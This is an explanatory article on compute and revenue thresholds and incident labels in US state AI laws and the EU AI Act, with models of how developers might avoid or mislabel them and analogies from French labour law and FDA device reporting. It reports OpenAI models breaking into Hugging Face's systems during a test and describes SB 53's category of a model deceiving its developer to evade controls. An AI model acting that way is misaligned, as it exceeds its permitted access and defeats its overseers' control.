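# Legal thresholds and labels in AI regulation and strategic mislabelling by developers

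## How AI laws attach duties to numbers and labels

Laws on artificial intelligence seldom apply to every AI system. Their duties begin when a company, a model or an event meets a condition set in the law, called a trigger. A trigger may be a number, called a threshold, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the developer's revenue last year. It may also be a label, such as "high-risk" or "critical safety incident". Under most of these laws, developers do the measuring or labelling before any official reviews it, so a developer that wants to avoid a duty has a reason to measure or label in its own favour. It is hard to establish whether developers act on that reason, because companies rarely make records of their motives available to outsiders.

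In California, a developer whose AI agent (a model that can operate computers by itself) breaks into another company's servers must tell the state only if the break-in counts as a "critical safety incident". In 2026, OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. The state said that the event did not meet the reporting threshold, as reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

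The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, as one of four kinds of event. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) and loss of control of a model, but each counts only if someone dies or gets hurt. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model carries out a break-in that injures nobody and takes the victim a few weeks to repair, the incident can fall outside all four categories,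 even though it would be a crime if a person did it.

New York and Illinois have since copied this definition almost word for word, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (the final text of the RAISE Act) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From January 2027, a company's reading of a single phrase will in practice settle the matter in three states.

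### The parts of a trigger

The room for choice sits in different places in different laws, so it helps to take a trigger apart. Each one has:

1. a subject, meaning the quantity or event that someone has to measure or describe;
2. a line between what is inside the law and what is outside;
3. a first decider, who applies the line to the facts before anyone else does;
4. a duty that follows;
5. a checker, who can disagree with the first decider (some triggers barely have one).

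SB 53 has separate triggers for models, companies and events. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. California's definition also counts the computing power a company intends to use, so the law can cover a developer from the first day of a training run. Illinois left out the wording about intention. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a company from avoiding this category by putting the model in a small subsidiary.

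Lawmakers can set the threshold in the statute or leave it to an official. The three states set it at 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded. The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. A Trump administration order that set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models left the figure to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The same article reports that a handful of models exceeded 10^26 in mid-2026, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If those projections are even roughly right, a threshold that lawmakers set to cover a few companies' flagship models will cover much of the industry without being amended.

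The developer is nearly always the first to decide whether a legal threshold or label applies, and there is a reasonable defence of this arrangement, known as self-classification. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that under SB 53 the state trusts frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it because they hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies get the power to verify. Developers probably have to go first because an official usually can't know how much computation a training run used, or that a model misbehaved in an internal test, until the company tells someone.

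The wording of a duty affects how much discretion a developer has when it first decides whether the duty applies. In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident", so a company that has not yet decided whether an incident has occurred can argue that the period has not started. In Illinois, the period starts when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In New York, it starts either then or when the developer determines that one has occurred. In those two states, at least on paper, a developer cannot delay the deadline by putting off its decision.

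All three states require each report to explain why the event qualifies. Their reporting sections do not require developers to record events they considered and ruled out. Officials can therefore read and correct a mistaken report, but the state has no record of an event that a developer wrongly ruled out.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer's duties depend largely on its revenue. A company that crosses only the compute threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Once its revenue passes $500 million, it becomes a "large frontier developer" and must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* provides civil penalties only for large frontier developers,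 and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million that hid an incident would be breaking the law but would face no fine under that section.

Checking looks like the weakest part of the state laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers file, and may review reports from the public. Outsiders cannot check those reviews, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the Office will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027, according to the codified text on the legal database CounselStack. The compute figure gets even less scrutiny, since SB 53 does not require transparency reports to include training compute, though it does require details such as the languages the model supports. New York and Illinois add a useful requirement that large frontier developers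 file a disclosure statement. The state publishes the names of those that have filed, so outsiders can notice when a developer is missing.

California's lawmakers seem to have recognized the problem, since they require the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the criteria, which include whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the determination is, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it.

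### Rules and standards

Lawyers divide legal tests into rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, fixes in advance what is allowed, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, requires someone to judge each case. The 10^26 threshold is a rule. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is a standard, and so is the "reasonable belief" that starts a deadline in Illinois. A rule is easy to apply and tells a company whether it will be covered before it spends money on training, but this also lets the company plan to stop just below the threshold. A standard is harder to plan around, but it gives whoever first applies it more room to argue and makes their decision harder for a critic to prove wrong. Many triggers combine the two. The EU's 10^25 figure creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A developer above it may argue that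 its model, exceptionally, does not, and the European Commission may decide that a model below it does. The American laws include specific numbers in their definitions of "catastrophic risk", but those definitions also require a "foreseeable and material risk", which is a standard.

The same label can also have two definitions within one law. SB 53's whistleblower protections, now the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, define "critical safety incident" differently from the Act's reporting rule. The whistleblower definition covers all foundation models, while the reporting rule covers only frontier models. For stolen or altered weights, the whistleblower definition counts property damage as well as death and injury. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and this led to $10 million of property damage but hurt nobody, the incident would meet the whistleblower definition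 but would not on its own meet the weight-theft test for reporting. A company spokesperson who said that no critical safety incident had occurred could therefore be right or wrong, depending on which definition applied.

### The main triggers in force or about to be

The table covers the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, and the three state laws. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The New York row follows the final version of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original on condition that amendments bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). The codified text, the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, has the same start date.

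| Law and trigger | Where the line lies | Main duty and deadline | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: model with systemic risk | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks; assess and reduce risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk system | Uses on a statutory list, such as hiring; safety parts of certain products | Risk management, documentation and a conformity assessment before sale | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Originally 2 August 2026; 2 December 2027 for listed uses under a postponement agreed in May 2026 |
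| EU AI Act: serious incident | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties | High-risk systems: 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure. Models with systemic risk: without undue delay | As above | Models: 2 August 2025. Systems: with the high-risk rules |
| California SB 53: frontier developer and large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations; for "large", also revenue above $500 million | Transparency report with each new model; if large, also a safety framework and regular risk summaries | $1 million per violation, large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
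| California SB 53: critical safety incident | The four kinds described above | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation, large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds and incident definition as SB 53 | Incidents: 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | 1 January 2027 |
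| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds and incident definition as SB 53 | Incidents: 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Yearly outside audit if large | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

In the Illinois row, the 2028 date applies to the safety framework and the audit. The incident section has no date of its own, so it takes effect with the rest of the Act in January 2027. The audit is the only compulsory outside check in the three state laws, but it covers only the section on frameworks and transparency, not the separate section on incident reporting. An auditor will see how the company says it identifies incidents, because the framework must describe that, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to check whether the company labelled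 a particular incident correctly.

The EU's "serious incident" label is broader than the American label in one way relevant to break-ins, because it includes serious harm to property with no billion-dollar minimum. The California text may also change. Diario TI reported that OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to add duties to monitor models during training and evaluation, which suggests that developers do not always lobby for duties to apply as narrowly as possible.

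### Honest, strategic and false labels

When a company's label exempts it from a duty, the label may be an honest judgment about a borderline case, a lawful choice made to stay outside the rule, or false. Public arguments about AI companies tend not to distinguish these cases, though each takes different evidence to prove.

A call is honest when the facts are close to the line and the company decided on the merits. The best evidence would be a written analysis from the time, ideally from before anyone knew whether the decision would become public, plus a history of close calls that went both ways. If all of a company's close calls fall on the unregulated side, it should explain why. It also helps if independent experts disagree when given the same facts. SB 53's deception category will probably produce close calls, because competent people can differ on whether one episode of a model hiding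 its actions "demonstrates" a higher catastrophic risk.

A developer that lawfully avoids a threshold does not mislabel itself. For example, one that ends a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations to stay under 10^26, and never meant to go further, is not a frontier developer. This is one form of strategic labelling, which means choosing a category because of its legal consequences. Proving it requires evidence of motive, such as an internal message or a plan that changed the week the law passed. There is nearly always a possible innocent explanation, such as that the money ran out, the model had stopped improving, or a smaller one was cheaper to run. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a single company acted strategically. Across many companies, an unexpected cluster just below a threshold, which economists call bunching, suggests that some are deliberately staying under it, but does not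 show which ones. Frontier AI has few developers, so there is little data for this kind of analysis.

To show that a label is false, a critic must establish what happened, or what the true compute total was, and explain why the legal definition covers it. The critic need not prove motive, because a company that miscounts its training compute has mislabelled its model just as much as one that lies about it. Motive does matter for punishment. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere belief that no competent engineer would share therefore gives no protection. The duty to report an incident has no good-faith exception, although a developer in California that honestly failed to recognise an incident could say that it had not "discovered" one.

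By these tests, the Hugging Face break-in is a poor example of a false label under SB 53, because the state itself put the event outside the definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, complained that the definition was too narrow. He told Pho that Governor Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and signing a narrower one.

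## When avoiding a threshold or label pays

A developer that stays outside an AI law saves the cost of complying, but it may have to train a smaller model than it wanted or risk a later challenge to how it described an incident. Two simple cost-benefit models show when the saving is worth it. Their dollar figures are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured the real ones.

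### Stopping below a number

Suppose a law covers any AI model whose training uses more than T operations, and complying costs a fixed amount F, however far above T the model is. Without the law, the developer would use x* operations, the point at which more compute stops paying for itself. If x* is above T, the developer can go ahead and pay F, or cut the run back to T and accept a less profitable model. Let the loss from cutting back be

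(k/2) × (ln(x*/T))²

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a dollar amount that sets how quickly the loss grows. The developer cuts back when this loss is smaller than F, which is the same as saying that ln(x*/T) is below √(2F/k).

The square matters most here. A developer loses almost nothing from a small cut, because the last bit of compute was barely worth buying, but the loss grows much faster than the cut does. With k at $400 million, the choices look like this:

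| Compute the developer wants | Loss from cutting back to T | Cuts back if F is $2 million? | Cuts back if F is $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% above T | $20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% above T | $1.8 million | Yes | Yes |
| 50% above T | $33 million | No | Yes |
| Twice T | $96 million | No | No |
| Ten times T | $1.06 billion | No | No |

When the duties cost $2 million (F), √(2F/k) is 0.1, so firms cut back if they wanted up to about 10% more compute than the threshold allows. When the duties cost $50 million, it is 0.5, and firms that wanted up to about 65% more cut back. Even cheap duties should therefore cause a little avoidance. But a developer planning a run of 10^27 operations would be very unlikely to give up a billion dollars to stay under California's threshold of 10^26.

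Economists call a sudden jump in cost at a legal line a notch. In *Buenas notches*, Slemrod (2013) divides the notches in tax law into quantity notches, which depend on an amount such as income, and characteristic notches, which depend on what kind of thing is being taxed. This division resembles the one between thresholds and labels in AI law. At a quantity notch, he expects bunching on the cheap side and a gap in the distribution on the expensive side. The compute model produces both. With F at $50 million, every developer that wanted to use between T and 1.65T of compute stops at T, which leaves that range empty, and developers with bigger plans don't change them.

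Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, worked out the theory for income tax. It centers on the marginal buncher, the person who is indifferent between moving down to the threshold and staying at the best point above it. In the compute example, this is the developer that wanted 1.65T. The marginal buncher marks the top of the gap above the threshold, and researchers can use the gap's width to infer how costly it is for people to adjust. If they knew that F was $50 million and saw a gap up to 1.65T, they could calculate that k was $400 million.

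In practice, many people don't respond to a threshold even when they would clearly gain. Kleven and Waseem studied tax thresholds in Pakistan and found that people earning just above one could have had more money and more leisure by reducing their income to the threshold, yet about 90% of wage earners in those ranges didn't. A frontier developer has better tax and legal advice than most Pakistani wage earners, but it may also find it hard to adjust. It may book chips long before a run starts, and fine-tuning after the main run can push the total over the threshold. A lack of bunching would therefore be weak evidence that developers don't care about a threshold.

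A developer may also be able to get below the threshold without training less, by arguing that part of a run should not count. Slemrod distinguishes real changes in behaviour from avoidance, which reduces the tax bill while changing little else. He has proposed that people change the timing of transactions most readily, then their accounting, and their real activity least. Suppose that avoidance costs a developer only a quarter as much as training less, so that k falls to $100 million. Developers would then get below the threshold from as much as 22% above it when F is $2 million, and from about 170% above it when F is $50 million. Vague counting rules could easily matter more than the size of the compliance bill.

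California's revenue threshold depends on the previous calendar year, so timing could matter. According to Slemrod, when the top US income tax rate rose between 1992 and 1993, the share of Wall Street bonuses paid before the end of the year went from a third to two thirds. A developer with revenue just under $500 million in December might similarly delay its next big contract until January, although accounting rules limit how far it can shift the revenue.

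The incentive to avoid a threshold varies by company. SB 53 places the duty to have a safety framework on the company, so a large developer takes it on when it starts its first frontier model. Keeping a later model below 10^26 operations avoids only the duties attached to that model. F is therefore large for a high-revenue company that has never crossed the line and much smaller for one that crossed it years ago. The leading labs probably have little reason to hold back a flagship model because of the compute threshold, so companies approaching it for the first time deserve more attention.

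### Choosing the milder label

A company can sometimes avoid a label by changing its product. *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) collects examples from tax law. American manufacturers avoided an excise tax on arrow shafts of 18 inches or more by making shafts 17.9 inches long. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, and manufacturers developed a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. This is strategic labelling without mislabelling, because the shafts really were 17.9 inches long. An AI company could similarly remove a function that would put its product on the EU's high-risk list.

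Incidents are different, because by the time anyone labels an incident it has already happened. The developer can only choose how to describe it. Let R be the cost of reporting, including staff time, legal advice, awkward questions and bad publicity. If the developer instead chooses a milder label that requires no report, there is a probability p that someone corrects it. The developer then pays a penalty P and suffers a loss of reputation L. The milder label pays when

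R > p(P + L)

For example, if R is $5 million, P is $1 million (California's maximum penalty for one violation) and L is $20 million, the milder label has an expected cost of $2.1 million when p is 10%, so it is cheaper than reporting. When p is 30%, its expected cost is $6.3 million, and reporting is cheaper. The two options cost the same when p is about 24%.

The penalty hardly affects this result. For a frontier developer too small to face California's civil penalty, P is zero, and the switching point rises only to 25%. Tripling P to $3 million lowers it to about 22%. A legislature would have to raise the penalty to $30 million to make reporting worthwhile at p = 10%. On these numbers, almost all of the pressure to report comes from reputation and the chance of being found out.

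That chance, p, is the probability that someone looks at the event times the probability that they then disagree with the developer. Suppose there is a 40% chance that anyone looks. If the event plainly meets the definition and a reviewer would disagree with the milder label 90% of the time, p is 36% and the developer reports the event. If the event is borderline and a reviewer would disagree only 25% of the time, p is 10% and the developer does better with the milder label. A purely self-interested developer would therefore report obvious incidents and lean towards the milder label for doubtful ones. Honest developers will also disagree with their critics mainly about doubtful cases, so it is hard for outsiders to tell honest and self-interested developers apart.

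The wording of the law also affects p. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) points out that a standard, unlike a rule, gets its precise content only after people have acted. A developer deciding whether an episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" must choose a label before any official has defined the phrase precisely, so a critic has no precedent to cite. Kaplow treats this as a separate question from how detailed a law is. SB 53's deception category, for example, has several carefully drafted conditions, yet the outcome can still depend on that one undefined phrase.

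The label model is a variation on the one in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). In that model, a person who has caused harm can admit it and pay a guaranteed sanction r, or stay quiet and pay a larger sanction s if an inspection finds them out, which happens with probability p. They admit it when r is no more than p times s. The state can therefore set r equal to ps and get everyone to confess. Deterrence stays the same, and inspectors save money because they no longer need to check people who confess. AI incident laws can't copy this directly, because R isn't a fine and the state controls only part of it.

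Kaplow and Shavell also consider acts of different seriousness, where a person might admit to something milder than what they did. They conclude that officials should check most often on people who report nothing, less often on people who report something mild, and never on people who admit to the worst act. For example, suppose the largest possible sanction is $20 million, and the sanction is $5 million for admitting the worst act and $2 million for admitting a milder one. Under their formula, officials check 25% of the people who report nothing and about 17% of those who report the milder act. Someone who did the worst act then expects to pay $5 million whichever report they file, so they gain nothing by lying.

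California's arrangement is nearly the opposite. Its officials must review the reports they receive, but they have no record of the events that developers ruled out. Reports from the public fill part of this gap, though the public seldom sees what happens inside a lab.

### Not investigating

Both choices in the label model assume that the developer knows what happened. The developer may do better by not investigating, because then it has nothing to label.

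A company has to investigate before it can fix anything, but it may be tempted not to, because investigating also creates documents and witnesses that make the company easier to catch. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) introduce this problem in *Environmental Self-Auditing* with the case of the Coors Brewing Company. During an expensive environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, Coors discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the violations without the company's own review.

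They show that ordinary fines can't solve this. In one of their examples, the regulator catches a violation 30% of the time if the firm has investigated and 15% of the time if it hasn't. If the violation does $10 million of harm, making a firm that has found the problem take the full harm into account requires a fine of about $33 million, because 30% of that is $10 million. But a firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only 15% of the fine, or $5 million. Finding and fixing the problem is therefore worth $10 million to the public but only $5 million to the firm. The incentive is even worse for problems that would cost too much to fix, because investigating those only doubles the firm's chance of a fine.

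In theory, regulators could solve this by fining a firm more when it didn't look, about $67 million in this example, so that the expected fine is $10 million either way. But regulators rarely know how hard a firm looked. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest some indirect measures, including an extra fine for harms that a firm would have fixed if it had known about them. They point out that US environmental criminal law tends to do the opposite, punishing a firm more severely if it knew about a harm and didn't fix it.

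American lawmakers have mostly tried to make it safer for firms to investigate themselves. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes how several states barred confidential documents from regular environmental self-audits from being used in lawsuits, while others proposed immunity for firms that reported and corrected their violations. In 1995 the federal Environmental Protection Agency began waiving the punitive part of its fines for firms that found a violation through systematic audits, disclosed it within 10 days and fixed it within 60. The waiver has further conditions and excludes violations that may cause serious harm, even though regulators most want to hear about those.

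The label model also covers this problem. Suppose that a developer sees odd activity in the logs of an internal test and thinks there is a 40% chance that it was a reportable incident. A proper investigation costs $0.5 million. If it confirms the incident, there will be records and several employees will know, so p is 30% and the developer reports at a cost of $5 million. The expected cost of investigating is therefore $0.5 million + 0.4 × $5 million, or $2.5 million. If the developer doesn't investigate, and there is only a 5% chance that an incident would come out anyway, the expected cost is 0.4 × 0.05 × $21 million, or $0.42 million, about a sixth as much.

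The reporting deadlines help only a little. Even the "reasonable belief" wording in New York and Illinois, which prevents a company from withholding facts it already has, doesn't by itself make the company look for more. The safety frameworks offer better protection because a large frontier developer has to follow what it wrote in them. A company that promised to investigate suspicious logs and didn't would be in breach whatever the logs contained.

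### Why a developer might report anyway

So far the models leave out an engineering reason to investigate: the developer may want to fix the fault. An AI model that broke out of one test could do the same thing on a customer's network. In the example above, investigating costs about $2.1 million more than looking away, and there was a 40% chance of a real incident. Investigating therefore pays if, when the incident is real, it lets the developer avoid a later loss of more than about $5.2 million, after subtracting the cost of the fix. Many serious faults would probably meet that condition, but minor ones often wouldn't, and a developer may not know which kind it has until it investigates.

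A reputation for candour also affects whether avoiding a label pays. Suppose that a prompt report earns the developer goodwill worth $3 million with officials, customers and its own staff. The net cost of reporting falls from $5 million to $2 million, just below the $2.1 million expected cost of the milder label at p = 10%, so reporting costs less even with weak enforcement. Goodwill is worth more to a company that expects to deal with the same officials for years. It also depends on people knowing about the report. California keeps reports out of its public records, so a developer that wants credit from anyone besides officials has to publish the incident itself. But confidentiality also reduces R, because a confidential report is less embarrassing than a public one, so the rule that prevents outsiders from checking reports may also encourage developers to file them.

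Keeping quiet about an incident is also less risky than denying it. A developer that fails to report an incident may have broken one duty. If it then publicly denies the incident, it may also break the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This possible second violation raises P, and whistleblower protections raise p because employees who know what happened have a way to report it. A company's lawyers may well prefer filing a report to signing a denial.

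These pressures sometimes lead a developer to report too much. If a routine report costs only $100,000, reporting pays whenever the chance of correction exceeds about 0.5%, so a cautious company will report events that almost certainly don't qualify. Kaplow and Shavell note that reporting also replaces an uncertain, larger sanction with a certain, smaller one, so a risk-averse company may report even when doing so costs slightly more on average.

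A long list of reports doesn't prove that a firm is being candid. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms might disclose their less serious violations in the hope that the regulator will stop looking for the worst ones. They add that a firm that has never investigated itself might even invent a moderate violation to mislead the regulator. An AI developer that promptly reported a series of small incidents might be unusually careful, or it might be trying to avoid further scrutiny. To tell which, an official would need to know about the incidents it didn't report.

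### A simulation of firms that learn where the line is

In the models above, the developer already knows where the line is and what each choice costs. Real firms have to learn this, partly by watching each other. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates this learning to see whether clearer rules lead firms to move closer to the limit. The question comes from Rules-as-Code, a movement for governments to publish legal obligations in a form that computers can test. A testable rule reduces accidental violations, but it may also make it easier for firms to find out how far they can legally go.

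The simulation has markets of 80 firms, each running for 240 periods. In every period, each firm picks one of seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Firms learn from experience which strategies are profitable and copy profitable competitors, while customers avoid firms that seem risky. The simulation first compares vague rules with clear ones, then compares fixed rules with several kinds of regulator that respond to what firms do. The main measure is the share of firms whose conduct falls in a narrow band just inside the legal limit. A separate measure tracks how many firms appear to be in that band in the regulator's noisy data, because clearer rules could improve the data without changing anyone's behaviour.

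He set out four hypotheses. First, clearer rules would make more firms appear close to the limit, but would bring their actual conduct closer only if firms used the clarity to find out how near they could go. Second, firms might copy profitable strategies for operating near the limit from each other. Third, if a regulator simply moved the limit after seeing harm, firms might regroup around each new limit, leaving the regulator chasing them. Fourth, rules designed to resist gaming would work mainly by reducing harm and making it less attractive to operate near the limit.

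In the simulation, clearer rules moved firms closer to the limit. The share whose conduct was in the band near the limit rose from 36.7% to 41.1%, while the share that appeared to be there rose from 28.1% to 40.3%. A regulator relying on its own data would have seen an increase of about 12 percentage points, when the actual increase was about 4. Average harm to consumers, on the simulation's scale, rose from 0.175 to 0.202. The rate of outright violations also rose, from 22% to 27%, which casts some doubt on the idea that clarity mainly helps firms comply.

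Imitation had a small effect. A regulator that adjusted the limit and its audits in response to harm reduced harm to 0.194, but left the share of firms near the limit almost unchanged at 40.9%. The design meant to resist gaming reduced that share to 38.0% and harm to 0.177. It made audits less predictable and added a check triggered by signs of harm, even when a firm was inside the limit, without increasing the expected number of audits. Most of the benefit came from the check on harm. When He removed it in a smaller set of runs, harm rose to 0.197, whereas removing the randomness in audits raised it only to 0.179. About 80% of firms still used edge strategies under the best design.

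These results call for some caution because He chose the inputs rather than taking them from a real industry. Three of the seven strategies aim for a point inside the narrow band, and all three are cheaper than ordinary compliance, so some crowding near the limit is built in and also appears under the vague rules. The "clear" rules also combine several changes, including faster adjustment and more copying. When He improved only the precision of the regulator's data, the share near the limit was 37.6%, barely above its level under vague rules. Widening the band from 0.045 to 0.080 cut the difference between clear and vague rules from 4.5 points to 1.2. The very small p-values show that the results are stable across random runs of the simulation, but He states that they do not measure sampling uncertainty in real firms.

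For AI law, the simulation is more relevant to compute thresholds than to incident labels. Even its vague rules have a true numerical limit, which firms can observe only imprecisely. Firms in the simulation cannot argue about what the limit means, whereas arguing about meaning is the main option open to a developer deciding whether an event was a critical safety incident.

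## What happened in other industries with thresholds and labels

Companies outside AI have faced legal thresholds and labels for decades, so researchers can study what firms did instead of simulating it. Four useful cases are French labour rules that began at 50 employees, American reports of deaths linked to medical devices, American disclosures of cyberattacks, and export limits on AI chips. The rates of avoidance in these cases probably don't carry over to AI developers, but the methods might.

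### French firms and the 50th employee

In the 2000s, a French firm took on many new duties when it reached 50 employees, including setting up a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing scheme and a works council (an elected staff body) with its own budget. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these duties cost.

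The method relies on the fact that, on a chart with logarithmic axes, the number of firms falls in nearly a straight line as firm size increases. In France the line broke at 50 employees. There was a peak at 49, then a dip, and from about 60 employees the line continued at a lower level. The American distribution had no such peak. About 12% of French firms with 49 employees had exactly 49 again the next year, while 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of those with 52 stayed the same size.

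The peak is the bunching that the theory of notches predicts. The lower line above 60 is more informative about the kind of cost involved, because a one-off cost would mainly affect firms near the threshold, while a cost per worker makes every larger firm a little smaller. Garicano and colleagues estimated that, for a manufacturing firm with n employees, where n is at least 50, the duties cost

0.023n − 0.94

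times one worker's annual wage. That is only about a fifth of a wage at 50 employees, but more than ten wages at 500. The 0.023 amounts to a 2.3% tax on labour. The negative fixed part surprised them, and they suggest that collecting the required information may help a firm run itself better. They put the total loss to the French economy at about 3.4% of GDP, mostly because wages didn't fall enough to offset the cost and unemployment rose instead. With fully flexible wages the loss would be 1.3%.

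These estimates rely mainly on the number of employees each firm declared on its tax return. Garicano and colleagues doubted that lying by firms mattered much. Hours per worker and investment also rose just below the threshold, and firms had no reason to fake those. Workers with contracts and pension rights are hard to hide, and France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Garicano and colleagues also checked whether groups were splitting themselves into small subsidiaries, and found the same break among firms that belonged to no group.

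Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, calculated how many employees each French firm should have put on its tax return. They used employers' reports on individual workers to the social security system, which calculates pensions and other benefits from them. In the recalculated figures, both the peak at 49 employees and the drop after it disappeared.

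They then compared the two figures firm by firm. Well away from the threshold, about half of firms declared fewer employees than the social security records implied. Near the threshold, about 70% did. The size of the errors is better evidence of intent than their number. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, and so on, so that the declared figure came to 49. Traces of this pattern remained among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

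If the tax returns were right and noise in the social security figures had blurred a real peak at 49, firms with a recalculated size of 48 should often have declared 49 employees. Askenazy and colleagues looked for a spike at that one-employee difference and didn't find it.

Firms could easily misreport their headcount on tax returns because inspectors were looking for undeclared workers. The headcount usually didn't affect the tax bill, so a false figure led to no fine. From 2010 it did affect one local tax for some firms, but the fine was only €200 per missing worker. France's statistical office considered the reported headcount unreliable because the tax authorities generally didn't check it.

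The false headcount still helped firms avoid their duties. The main duties legally depended on full-time equivalents, which unions and employees couldn't calculate because they had no access to the payroll data. But they could look up the declared headcount in public company records. Among firms with a single site, the share with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but didn't jump when full-time equivalents, the legal trigger, reached 50. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had not reported a works council election to the government.

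Some of this was confusion. Even at sizes where the count didn't affect a firm's duties, only 10% to 20% of firms declared exactly the figure that Askenazy and colleagues calculated, and 20% to 40% declared too many employees. Some employers seem to have thought that the duties began at 51. Experts could disagree too. In one case, workers claimed a profit-sharing payment for 2005. For November 2004, the works council's auditor counted 50.31 workers and the employer's auditor counted 49.98. France's highest civil court accepted the higher figures in 2017, after about eight years of litigation.

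It is less certain how much real shrinkage remains. Garicano and colleagues also found a weaker break but similar cost estimates in social security data. Askenazy and colleagues object that the ready-made full-time-equivalent figure omits many jobs that should count, and they see no clear break in either that figure or their own. They also found that firms declaring 49 employees later increased their real staff about as much as firms just over the threshold did. Real headcounts near the threshold varied slightly less from year to year, which suggests a small real effect. Misreporting therefore probably explains most of the peak, and the cost estimate of 3.4% of GDP looks too high, although Askenazy and colleagues don't offer a replacement.

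### Deaths that companies filed under other labels

American manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE. The person filing a report categorizes it as death, injury, malfunction or other. They should choose "death" if the device might have contributed to a patient's death or if the cause of death is unknown.

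Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, looked for reports that mentioned a death in their written description but were filed under another category. They used a language-processing program to search reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired". The program picked out 290,141 reports of a serious injury or death, of which the filers had labelled about 52% as deaths. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 of the others and found that the patient had died in 23% of them. At that rate, the patient had died in about 31,552 of the reports not labelled as deaths.

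The 23% is the share of reports under other labels that described a death, while the share of all deaths that were in the wrong category was 17%. *Medical device-related deaths being 'miscategorized' in key US database, study finds*, an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, wrongly gives 23% as the share of deaths. An earlier count did find a rate that high for one product, the MitraClip heart valve device. Filers had put 97 of 392 patient deaths under injury or malfunction, according to Cardiovascular News' *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter*.

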